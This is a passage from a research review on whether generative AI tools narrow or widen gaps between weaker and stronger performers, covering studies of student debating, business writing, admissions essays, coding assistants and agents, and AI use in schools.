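*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found that stronger students gained more from using ChatGPT in a debating competition at two Spanish universities. In this randomised trial, run in spring 2023, all 142 students first debated without AI. Half then had a 20-minute lesson in using ChatGPT and prepared up to three more debates with it, while the others could use only ordinary internet sources. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate out of 50.

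ChatGPT raised scores by 0.15 SD on average, but the effect was not statistically significant. Among students with merit scholarships, those with ChatGPT averaged 33.8 points and those without it 30.2. Among the other students, the averages were 31.0 with ChatGPT and 30.5 without it. When Roldán-Monés instead split students by their scores in the first debate, the top half gained from ChatGPT and the bottom half did not.

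The evidence for these differences is weaker than the averages suggest:

- Only 21 students had merit scholarships, and only about nine of them got ChatGPT.
- ChatGPT helped scholarship holders by 3.8 points more than it helped the others in the simplest analysis. After adjustment for students' backgrounds, the difference was 3.1 points and significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. The split by first-debate score weakened in the same way.
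- Scholarship holders were no better at debating to begin with, averaging 29.4 points in the first round, the same as everyone else. But 95 per cent of them felt comfortable in the language of the debate, compared with 52 per cent of the others, so they may have gained more because of their language skills.
- The paper gives the gain for the top half of debaters as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another. The average scores it reports, 32.0 with ChatGPT and 30.3 without, imply a gain of about 0.4 SD.

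Still, the two measures of ability gave results in the same direction, even though they identified largely different students. The judges' marks also suggest why debating might differ from writing. ChatGPT made the weaker students' positions clearer but did not improve their evidence, rhetoric or rebuttals, while scholarship holders improved on all three. Roldán-Monés argues that people with less skill can copy a good written answer but can't rely on copying in a live argument. Students prepared with AI but had to speak without it, so the debates measured something between assisted performance and learning.

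### A business problem with and without AI

Most of these studies compared similar people, such as students at the same university or agents doing the same job. Cruces and colleagues instead compared people with very different amounts of education, recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any degree or other course. The other 654 had completed more than half of one, and most had finished.

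Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to read a report with a chart and a table, work out what had gone wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Afterwards, without AI, everyone explained the problem's root cause in their own words and answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the chart and one about a fact in the report.

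These are the average scores, in SD of the less educated group without AI.

| | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply to the boss** | | |
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| **Questions afterwards, without AI** | | |
| Less educated | 0 | 0.17 |
| More educated | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.20 |

AI reduced the gap between less and more educated people's reply scores by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 SD, and the difference between the two groups' gains was highly significant. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. Only 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated AI users scored at or near the maximum, so a ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the narrowing. Another AI model marked the replies and might have favoured AI-written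 text, but two economics students marked a tenth of them by hand and gave similar scores.

On the questions afterwards, the gap was smaller among people who had used AI (0.20 SD) than among those who hadn't (0.30 SD), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The plausible effects of AI range from closing the gap completely to widening it by about 0.13 SD. Education mattered less for these questions even among people who never had AI, so comparing the 0.20 with the 0.55 in the replies doesn't show that most of the narrowing lasted.

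Access to AI raised less educated people's later scores by 0.17 SD, a statistically significant gain that came from the question about the root cause. But they were answering questions about a problem they had worked on only minutes earlier. They could have repeated a good explanation from the assistant without being any better at diagnosing the next problem. Cruces and colleagues make the same distinction and avoid calling the gain learning.

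Time spent on the task seems to have mattered. The researchers divided people with AI by how long they spent on the task and how much of it they asked the assistant to help with. Among those who asked for help with much of the task, quick and slow workers submitted equally good replies. Once they no longer had the AI, however, the slow workers scored about 0.67 SD higher than the quick ones. Nobody assigned people to work slowly, so the slow workers may have been more conscientious or interested.

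In the chat records, the two education groups sent the assistant about the same number of messages and asked for help with a similar share of the task. But the less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their reply unchanged, while the more educated users gave more detailed instructions and more often combined the AI's text with their own. Pasting a good answer helps users catch up on that reply but probably does little to teach them to write the next one.

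### Learning a new topic with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes followed people for longer. They tested undergraduates without AI right after the students had studied a new topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and again a week later. The July 2026 version of the paper reports a gain from AI of 0.27 SD on both tests, while another version reports 0.28 SD on the first and 0.21 SD on the second.

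The gain shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 5.1 over the week, but stayed the same in standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out. Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, since about 17 per cent of students who had been allowed AI broke the rules on the first test, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a third of the immediate gain.

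The reported gains were concentrated among "middle-performing students", a phrase that describes where test scores rose, not students' prior attainment. With AI, more students got at least three of the five questions right, but hardly any more got four or five. A student who ended up in the middle could have started with high or low grades.

When Contractor and Reyes grouped students by their earlier results, the weakest gained least from AI. The quarter with the lowest college grades gained 0.05 SD, while the other three quarters gained between 0.19 and 0.29. The pattern was similar when they grouped students by their scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test: the bottom quarter gained 0.06 and the third quarter gained the most, at 0.40. If these estimates are right, AI widened the learning gap between the weakest students and the rest. But each quarter had only about 50 students,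 half of them without AI, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The average SAT score was 1386 out of 1600, so the weakest quarter at this college would be strong students in most places.

Some students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things, while others had it write for them. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations (SD).

| | Asked for explanations | Had text written |
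|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI allowed | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Test straight afterwards, without AI | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.29 | +0.19 |

Having ChatGPT write the text improved only the first essay. Students who asked for explanations benefited very little on their first essay and may have benefited on their second, but that gain (0.22 SD) was not statistically significant.

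The two groups differed much less clearly in their test scores. Both did better than students without AI, and the gap between them a week later was 0.10 SD, far too small to be meaningful with roughly three dozen students in one group and two dozen in the other. The sorting is also uncertain. An AI model read the chats and put 32 per cent of users in the group that had ChatGPT write text for them, but the figure in another version of the paper is only 9 per cent. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

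The less educated adults in Argentina pasted more of the AI's text than the more educated adults did. If weaker students are also more likely to have AI write for them, their essays could catch up while they learn less than their classmates from the same tool.

### Admissions essays

Applicants write college admissions essays at home, with whatever help they like. Richer families have long been able to pay for coaching, so one might expect a free chatbot to help poorer applicants most. Researchers have studied who uses AI for these essays and whether it helps them get in.

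In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), Lee, Borchers and colleagues at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon analysed 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school from 2020 to 2024. They counted applicants as low-income if the university had waived their application fee for financial need. They estimated how much of each essay came from AI by comparing its wording with essays written before ChatGPT and essays they generated with GPT-4o.

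In the 2024 round, the estimated share of AI text averaged 10 per cent for low-income applicants and 8 per cent for the rest. About 40 per cent of each group showed no sign of AI, but 23 per cent of low-income applicants were in the heaviest-use category, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The method also estimated 3 to 5 per cent AI text in essays written before ChatGPT, so part of these figures is error. The two groups' essays became more alike on measures such as word length and variety of vocabulary.

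Low-income applicants did not catch up in admissions. The share of them whom the university admitted or put on its waiting list fell from 12.9 to 12.3 per cent, while the share for other applicants rose from 23.6 to 26.3 per cent. Applicants whose essays contained more AI text were also more likely to be rejected, and this link was stronger for low-income applicants. Lee and colleagues estimate that low-income applicants whose essays were 13 per cent AI text had 22 per cent lower odds of admission than low-income applicants with the same grades and test scores who did not use AI. For better-off applicants, the odds were 11 per cent lower.

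Those percentages exaggerate the contrast because the low-income applicant had a lower chance to begin with. If each applicant started with their group's average chance, the better-off applicant's would fall from about 26 to 24 per cent and the low-income applicant's from about 12 to 10 per cent. Each would lose a little over two percentage points, which is a fifth of the low-income applicant's original chance.

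None of this shows that using AI caused the rejections, since applicants with weaker applications may use AI more. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined the full files of nearly 7,500 applicants to a master's programme in public policy, including recommendation letters and work experience. The programme banned AI, but in 2025 a commercial detector judged that 56 per cent of applicants had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each such essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After the researchers accounted for about 400 features of each application, the gap fell to 1.5 points, so about four-fifths of the original gap reflected other differences between applicants.

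The remaining penalty may be real. AI improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most. But when Isley and colleagues compared essays of similar quality, the penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay. They also asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess which were AI-written. The officers guessed right more often than chance and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Using AI can therefore hurt an applicant even when it improves the essay, if the reader thinks AI wrote it.

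Lee and colleagues had less detailed data. They adjusted for grades, test scores, school type and honours but not for recommendation letters, so some of the difference between income groups may come from parts of the application they couldn't see. They say their data cannot establish cause. Other things changed at the same time, including the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions.

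The gap in success rates widened by 3.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Even if AI text did cause rejections at the estimated rates, it would account for only a little under one point of that, given each group's average use.

### Gaps with AI and gaps without it

With AI, weaker performers at least partly caught up in office writing, customer support, students' essays and exams, and the Argentine business task. The exception among these studies was debating, where students had to do the speaking themselves. It is much less clear that weaker performers catch up in what they can do without AI. The gap in unaided performance may have narrowed slightly in Argentina, the Turkish school trial was inconclusive about whether it changed, and the results for American undergraduates weakly suggest that it widened.

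Some gaps in unaided performance may still be narrowing by amounts too small for these experiments to detect. The experiment in Argentina had 1,174 people, more than most, and its researchers estimated a narrowing of 0.10 SD on the questions afterwards. A similar experiment would need about 13,000 people to reliably detect a narrowing of that size.

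## Do coding assistants help beginners or experts more?

Programmers' work leaves a detailed record, so researchers can measure how much code people produce with and without AI. The first popular coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Chat assistants came next, answering questions and writing code on request. The newest tools, coding agents, take an instruction and edit the files themselves.

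A beginner who uses an assistant to produce as much code as an expert may still be unable to write or check that code alone. Most of the large studies measured only output.

### Autocomplete at three large firms

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the firms gave randomly chosen developers or teams early access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Developers who took up Copilot completed about 26 per cent more pull requests (batches of code submitted for colleagues to review) a week, with a plausible range from 6 to 46 per cent.

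Only Microsoft's data included seniority. Copilot raised output by 40 per cent among developers in junior grades and by 7 per cent in senior grades. Recent hires gained 39 per cent and longer-serving staff 13 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.21), because developers' weekly output varies widely.

Being offered Copilot had significantly different effects on junior and senior developers. It raised juniors' output by 13 per cent and seemed to lower seniors' output by 8 per cent. Uptake explains little of this, since 79 per cent of juniors and 74 per cent of seniors eventually tried the tool, and lower uptake can't turn a gain into a loss. Either Copilot got in the way of some senior developers or the estimate for them is too low by chance. Juniors probably gained more, but they were already professional engineers at Microsoft, so the result may not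 apply to someone learning to program.

### Experts working on code they know well

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied much more experienced people. Its 2025 trial covered 246 tasks by 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent.

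That result is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4 per cent for the 47 new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are larger, because the developers who liked AI most were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

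Neither trial included beginners, so neither can show whether experts gain less. The first does show that skilled programmers don't always benefit. Someone who knows a project thoroughly can often write a change quickly, so an assistant can save them little time.

### Public code

Experienced programmers came out ahead in Daniotti and colleagues (2026), *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of 160,097 developers in six countries who had published Python code on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Nobody had recorded which code came from AI, so the researchers trained a program to recognise it:

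1. They collected functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable AI existed.
2. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description.
3. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart. Given one of each, it picks out the AI function about 96 per cent of the time.
4. The researchers ran it on five million functions published from 2019 to 2024, then compared each American developer's output at different levels of AI use.

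By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 37 per cent of the functions published by American newcomers to GitHub and 27 per cent of those published by the most experienced users. Using AI for 29 per cent of one's code, the American average, was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). Experienced developers had a 6.2 per cent increase, while early-career developers had no significant gain.

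These separate results don't test whether the two groups differ. The classifier's mistakes also make AI's effect look smaller than it is, and may matter more for newcomers, whose AI use is estimated from less published code. AI use wasn't randomised, so developers may have turned to it when they were busier anyway.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that less active developers gained more from AI coding tools. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted the tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180 per cent. Finished software releases rose by only 30 per cent, because people still had to review the code and decide what to publish.

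### Agents at work

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that engineers who adopted them merged 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Among engineers without access to Claude Code, the odds of trying Copilot CLI were about 13 per cent lower for juniors than for mid-level engineers. But in weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, the increase in merged pull requests was larger for juniors and senior managers than for mid-level engineers, who merged 21 per cent more.

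These results compare each engineer's weeks with an agent to the same engineer's weeks without one. An engineer who spends a week in meetings neither uses the agent nor submits code, so part of the apparent gain may only reflect whether people coded that week. This problem is probably worst for senior managers, who may have many such weeks. Newly hired engineers were also still settling in, which would raise their output with or without an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells these tools. They describe the results by usage as associations.

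### Does the type of tool decide who gains?

Autocomplete might suit beginners because it supplies code they can't write from memory. For example, a beginner may know that she needs to loop through a list but not remember the syntax. An expert could have typed the loop herself, and reading the suggestion takes time.

An agent that does the whole task leaves the person with different work. She has to say exactly what the program should do, divide it into manageable pieces, notice mistakes and judge whether the result is good enough. Experts have practised all of this. A simple formula shows what each person saves:

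$$\text{time saved} = W - S - p \times C$$

Here *W* is the time a programmer would need to write the code herself, *S* the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work, *p* the chance that the agent makes a mistake, and *C* the time she loses if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would need 60 minutes to write the code, spends 20 on instructions and checking, and loses 20 if there is a mistake. A beginner would need 180 minutes and spends 15, but loses 300 if there is a mistake because she discovers it much later. If the agent errs half the time, the expert saves 30 minutes on average and the beginner 15. If it errs one time in ten, the expert saves 38 and the beginner 135. With these numbers, beginners gain more than experts when the agent errs less than about 45 per cent of the time.

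Unreliable coding agents may help experts more, and reliable ones may help beginners more, as long as the tasks stay the same. But people tend to give better agents harder tasks, which could push the failure rate back up.

If autocomplete favoured beginners and agents favoured experts, the large studies should have divided by type of tool, and they did not.

| Study | Tools | Who gained more output |
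|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Probably junior developers |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat, to the end of 2024 | Experienced developers |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete, then agents, 2022–26 | Less active developers |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, early 2026 | Junior engineers and senior managers |

Direct evidence only slightly supports the explanation for autocomplete. At Microsoft, previously less productive developers accepted 25.9 per cent of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.2 per cent for more productive ones. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to explain much of the gap in the two groups' gains.

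Further evidence suggests that working with agents takes expertise. RDEL's newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of Cursor's agent in which people with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often. With autocomplete, less experienced people had accepted more. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of 19 Cursor users in which those who handed over a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it up. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

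Students may find it harder to check the code an AI agent writes than to tell the agent what to do. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports a survey of 33 students who had used agents for a course project. While 61 per cent thought they could write instructions that got the result they wanted, only 36 per cent thought they could judge whether the code was correct. Most of the students had already worked in software development, so complete beginners might be even less confident.

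Thorgeirsson and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested how well 100 university students could build programs by describing them in ordinary language, without touching the code. Students who knew more computer science did better, even after the researchers accounted for general cognitive ability. Better writers also did better.

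Differences in help from colleagues could reconcile these results with juniors' gains at Microsoft. At a large firm, someone else often defines a junior engineer's task and a colleague reviews her code before it goes in, which supplies much of the judgement she lacks. A newcomer working alone on a public project has to rely on her own judgement. This explanation would fit the results of both Cui and Daniotti, but not the larger gains among less active developers on GitHub, unless many of those were experienced people who rarely publish code. Students doing homework are more like the newcomer working alone.

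### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study connected to Anthropic, measured both learning and output in a trial with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's main concepts, on reading code and on finding errors.

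The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. Because the sample was small, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, according to The Decoder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four people without it did not.

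The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when an agent writes the code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them this skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
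|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

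People without AI averaged about 65 per cent, so the seven participants who asked only about concepts learned about as much as this comparison group and finished a little sooner. The 86 per cent comes from two people. Because participants chose how to work, the table can't show that a student who copied the best scorers' habits would do as well.

Scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, but only four participants had less than four years of experience, so the trial can't show whether novices lose more than experts. The artificial setup may also have made the loss bigger, since participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish as quickly as they could.

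### Students with more and less prior skill

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied both prior skill and coding agents in *(Im)Paired Programming*. Fifty-four computer science students took a quiz on web programming, then built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. A randomly chosen group had an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code and added new features to it, this time all with the limited chatbot.

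Students who had done better on the initial quiz built better pages with the chatbot, but prior skill made no detectable difference with the agent because nearly everyone did well. Stronger students still understood their code better whichever tool they had used, and the agent lowered understanding by more than 0.8 SD on average.

Students who had used the agent did only slightly better at adding features, although they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the agent had affected the quality of the first pages. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand least.

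The "novices" in this experiment had been coding for more than five years on average, and most were postgraduates, so they were not beginners. The agent succeeded partly because the task came with a complete list of requirements. In the experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, students had to put what they wanted into words, and prior skill did matter.

Trials that compare types of AI teaching provide little evidence on whether beginners or experts benefit more. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 learners used an unrestricted chatbot, a chatbot that held back full solutions, or the second chatbot plus a workbench for running and debugging code. Learners with lower starting scores gained more with all three, as people with more room to improve usually do, and there was no sign that any one tool favoured them more than the others (p = 0.58). The trial had no group that studied without AI. Beginners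 probably gained more in the Taipei Python course, but it varied the practice problems, not the assistant.

A larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked in their practice records for a pattern typical of the AI era. Users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, except for those who had made the teams for two elite competitions that ban AI. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more towards the pattern tended to do better there.

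This could mean that strong programmers learn well with AI and weaker ones don't. Or the elite group may look unharmed because contest teams pick people who can already perform without AI, so anyone who let it replace practice would have been less likely to get in. The study itself suggests this second explanation, and it can't separate talent from good habits.

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education. About two-thirds of the studies reported that students relied too much on the agents and learned superficially. That proportion does not measure how much learning students lost, or whether weaker students lost more.

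### Beginners who start with agents

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gives complete beginners a current agent for a whole course and then tests them without it. The closest trial in age and inexperience, described by Contractor and Reyes, dates from 2023 and had 69 novices aged 10 to 17. It used OpenAI's Codex, which was then a model that wrote code on request, not the agent that now has that name. *AgentForge* (2026) notes that most research on novices uses isolated exercises, whereas agents are most useful on larger projects.

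Direct comparisons of autocomplete with agents are also missing. The evidence that they favour different people comes from separate studies with different workers, years and measures of success. A trial could randomly give students autocomplete, an agent or no AI, with half of each group new to programming. To reliably detect a 0.3 SD difference in an agent's effect on beginners and experienced students, the agent and no-AI groups alone would need about 1,400 students in total, roughly 25 times as many as Balepur and colleagues had.

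Even a good study of today's professionals could not settle the question for students, because the experts who now get the most from agents mostly learned to specify, debug and judge code by writing it themselves for years. It is not known whether someone who has always had an agent can acquire the same judgement, by reviewing its work or in some other way.

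## Why do some studies favour weak students and others strong ones?

Stronger pupils gained more from a chatbot in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, beginners probably gained more from adaptive practice in Taipei, and weaker workers caught up in customer support. These studies differ in age group, subject, tool and test, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. But some of the usual explanations fit the results much better than others.

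### With or without AI

Results differ most clearly between work people did with AI and tests they took without it. In trials in Turkey and Argentina, AI narrowed the performance gap while people used it, but neither trial clearly showed a narrower gap once they worked alone.

This explains why experiments on office work look more equalising than experiments in schools. It doesn't explain why Sierra Leone and Taipei differ, since students in both places took their tests without AI. It also doesn't predict who keeps a gain when they later work without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones.

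### Answers or hints

A tool that gives answers lets students skip practice, so one that gives hints should teach more, and on average it usually does. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. In four, learners steered away from having AI do the work later scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher. One of the four was the Turkish trial, where pupils with the guarded version scored 0.18 SD higher in the exam than pupils with the plain one. In one of the other two, students with a tutor that guided them step by step learned no more than students with ChatGPT.

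The Turkish figure is less certain than the trial's size of nearly a thousand pupils suggests. According to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which re-analyses the data, the researchers assigned classes using a program that matched the three groups on observable characteristics, rather than strictly at random. Six of the 13 classes with the plain chatbot also had teachers who taught no class in another group. The main analysis compares classes that share a teacher, so those six provide almost no information about the chatbot's effect.

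Giving hints instead of answers also doesn't determine which students gain most. Gemini rarely gave pupils in Sierra Leone a direct solution, yet the stronger pupils pulled ahead, possibly because a hint only helps someone who can act on it. A reminder to find a common denominator helps a pupil who has forgotten that step, but not one who never understood fractions.

### Teachers and schools

Supervision seems to raise the average gain. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in maths learning, estimates an effect of 0.68 SD when AI supplemented ordinary teaching, 0.21 SD when students used it on its own and 0.09 SD when it replaced a teacher. These figures come from different studies, so something other than supervision may explain the differences. For example, supplementary AI often adds study time, and the same analysis finds that effects grow by about 0.14 SD each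 time the hours of use double.

Stronger students gained more in both Sierra Leone and Nigeria, even though teachers supervised the sessions, so supervision doesn't guarantee that weaker students catch up with their classmates. It could still affect the gap between schools if richer schools are better able to provide it.

Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals for *AI Diffusion Gaps* between December 2025 and February 2026. By June 2025, 90 per cent of the schools had teachers who used AI and about 64 per cent had given staff some training in it. Fifty-eight per cent of schools had no written policy on AI, and 76 per cent had no licence for an AI tutor.

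The researchers combined seven measures into an index of how far each school had built AI into its work:

- a written policy, and how much it covers
- whether the school encourages students to use AI within clear rules
- how early teachers adopted AI
- how many tasks the principal uses AI for
- how much AI the principal expects the school to use in three years
- a licence for an AI tutor
- staff training

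Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored slightly lower on the index, by 0.07 to 0.11 SD for each SD of disadvantage. An earlier survey by the research organisation RAND found a larger difference on a simpler question. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, 25 per cent of principals in low-poverty schools said their school or district offered guidance on AI, compared with 13 per cent in high-poverty schools.

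Money doesn't explain the pattern well. Private schools scored about 0.4 SD below ordinary public schools, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.23 to 0.33 SD below. Spending per pupil did not strongly predict a school's score. District size accounted for about 36 per cent of the gap between richer and poorer public schools, perhaps because a large district can write one policy and organise one training programme for many schools. Schools whose principals thought AI had improved learning scored about 0.5 SD higher, but these principals were not concentrated in richer schools.

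Fewer than 2 per cent of invited principals took part. Campos and Singleton weighted the answers so that the sample resembled schools nationally, and randomly varied the payment for taking part. Higher payments brought in more reluctant principals, but the gaps stayed about the same, so the low response probably doesn't explain them.

The effect on learning is probably small. Even if pupils learned 0.2 SD more in schools that scored one SD higher on the index, which would be a large effect, a 0.11 SD difference between schools would widen the learning gap by only about 0.02 SD (0.11 × 0.2). A low score may also be harmless, because some schools may have decided to keep AI out of lessons, which lowers their score.

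### Reading and subject knowledge

Students may need some knowledge to ask a good question and understand the reply. In Sierra Leone, pupils' starting maths scores predicted who gained more, but their starting reading scores did not.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan tested whether prior knowledge matters when students study alone. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, friends or anything else except a language model. Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam with one page of notes.

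The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent and the comparison group 48 per cent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. However, 20 students in the comparison group and nine in the ChatGPT group dropped out before the exam, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

Neither students' grades nor their pre-test scores significantly affected how much they gained from ChatGPT (p = 0.59 and p = 0.2), but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A looser analysis fits the idea that prior knowledge matters. Among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most. This pattern was weaker among students with ChatGPT, and those who knew least seemed to get no extra benefit from it. Anand and Idan suggest that these students didn't know what to ask or how to tell whether an explanation was complete.

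### Skill in using AI

The students who gained most from ChatGPT in that experiment had more of what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write clear prompts, check the replies and refine them. Novices (students who got fewer than eight of 15 questions right beforehand) gained more than others if they had this skill and much less if they lacked it. If that is right, equal access to the same model could create a gap that grades don't predict.

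The weak point is how the researchers measured the skill. In one place the paper lists it among the traits that students rated in themselves in a survey. Elsewhere it says that students did not rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, but it describes no test. The difference matters because a student who rates herself highly may simply be confident.

The researchers also tried three ways of helping novices who used ChatGPT: a concept map, an extra hour of study a day, and the chance to work together. The map listed the main topics and a sensible order for studying them. The randomly chosen group that got it averaged 45 per cent in the exam, compared with 38 per cent for novices with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out (an SD of 14 percentage points against 22). Students with little AI skill seemed to benefit most from the map. The group that studied for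 an extra hour a day did no better than novices with ChatGPT alone.

The result for concept maps is promising but weak. The gain was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, and if half the students were in the ChatGPT group, each set of novices had at most about 22 people. Students who already knew the subject didn't get the map, so the experiment can't show whether it would narrow the gap in a class where everyone had one.

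Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, recorded how students used AI. They recruited 318 students from Chinese universities of very different rank to learn either Python or game theory in a session of about two hours. Two-thirds, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o while studying, completing an assignment and revising. Everyone took the exam without it.

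The researchers read each AI user's chats from the assignment. They recorded whether the student had tried the problem first, what she asked for and how she changed her answer afterwards. They then sorted the 212 AI users by their main way of working.

| What the student mainly did | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use the AI | 33 | 5 |
| Copied its answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
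| Tried the problem first, then asked | 47 | 16 |
| Checked or questioned its replies | 7 | 5 |
| Found and corrected its mistakes | 24 | 0 |

Students who tried problems first, checked replies or corrected mistakes scored higher in the exam than students without AI, but those who copied answers or ignored the AI did not. The productive habits were more common among advantaged students. In game theory, students were about 17 percentage points more likely to have them for each step up in university rank (low, middle or high), and 16 points for each step up in prior knowledge.

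These habits explain only part of the advantage. Among AI users, controlling for them weakened the links between background and exam scores by 14 to 19 per cent in game theory and by 31 to 32 per cent in Python. The Python links were then no longer statistically significant, but about two-thirds of each remained and the course had only 54 AI users.

The evidence on habits is correlational, because students were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how to use it. A student who already partly understands a problem is more likely to try it before asking, so trying first may be a sign of ability as well as a cause of learning. The same objection applies to skill with a chatbot in Anand and Idan's experiment, because curious or careful students may be better both at questioning a chatbot and at learning from anything.

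The randomised part of Yi and colleagues' experiment does not establish whether access to AI widens or narrows gaps in learning. Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge gained slightly more from access in both courses, but none of the differences was significant.

A better test is to teach good habits to a random half of students. Several experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes did roughly this, with mixed results. In a study by Gallegos, written advice on using AI raised later scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In one by Franco and colleagues, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores, so pasting may be partly a symptom of not understanding the work. Both results are averages, so they don't show whether the advice helped weaker students most.

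### Narrow and open-ended tasks

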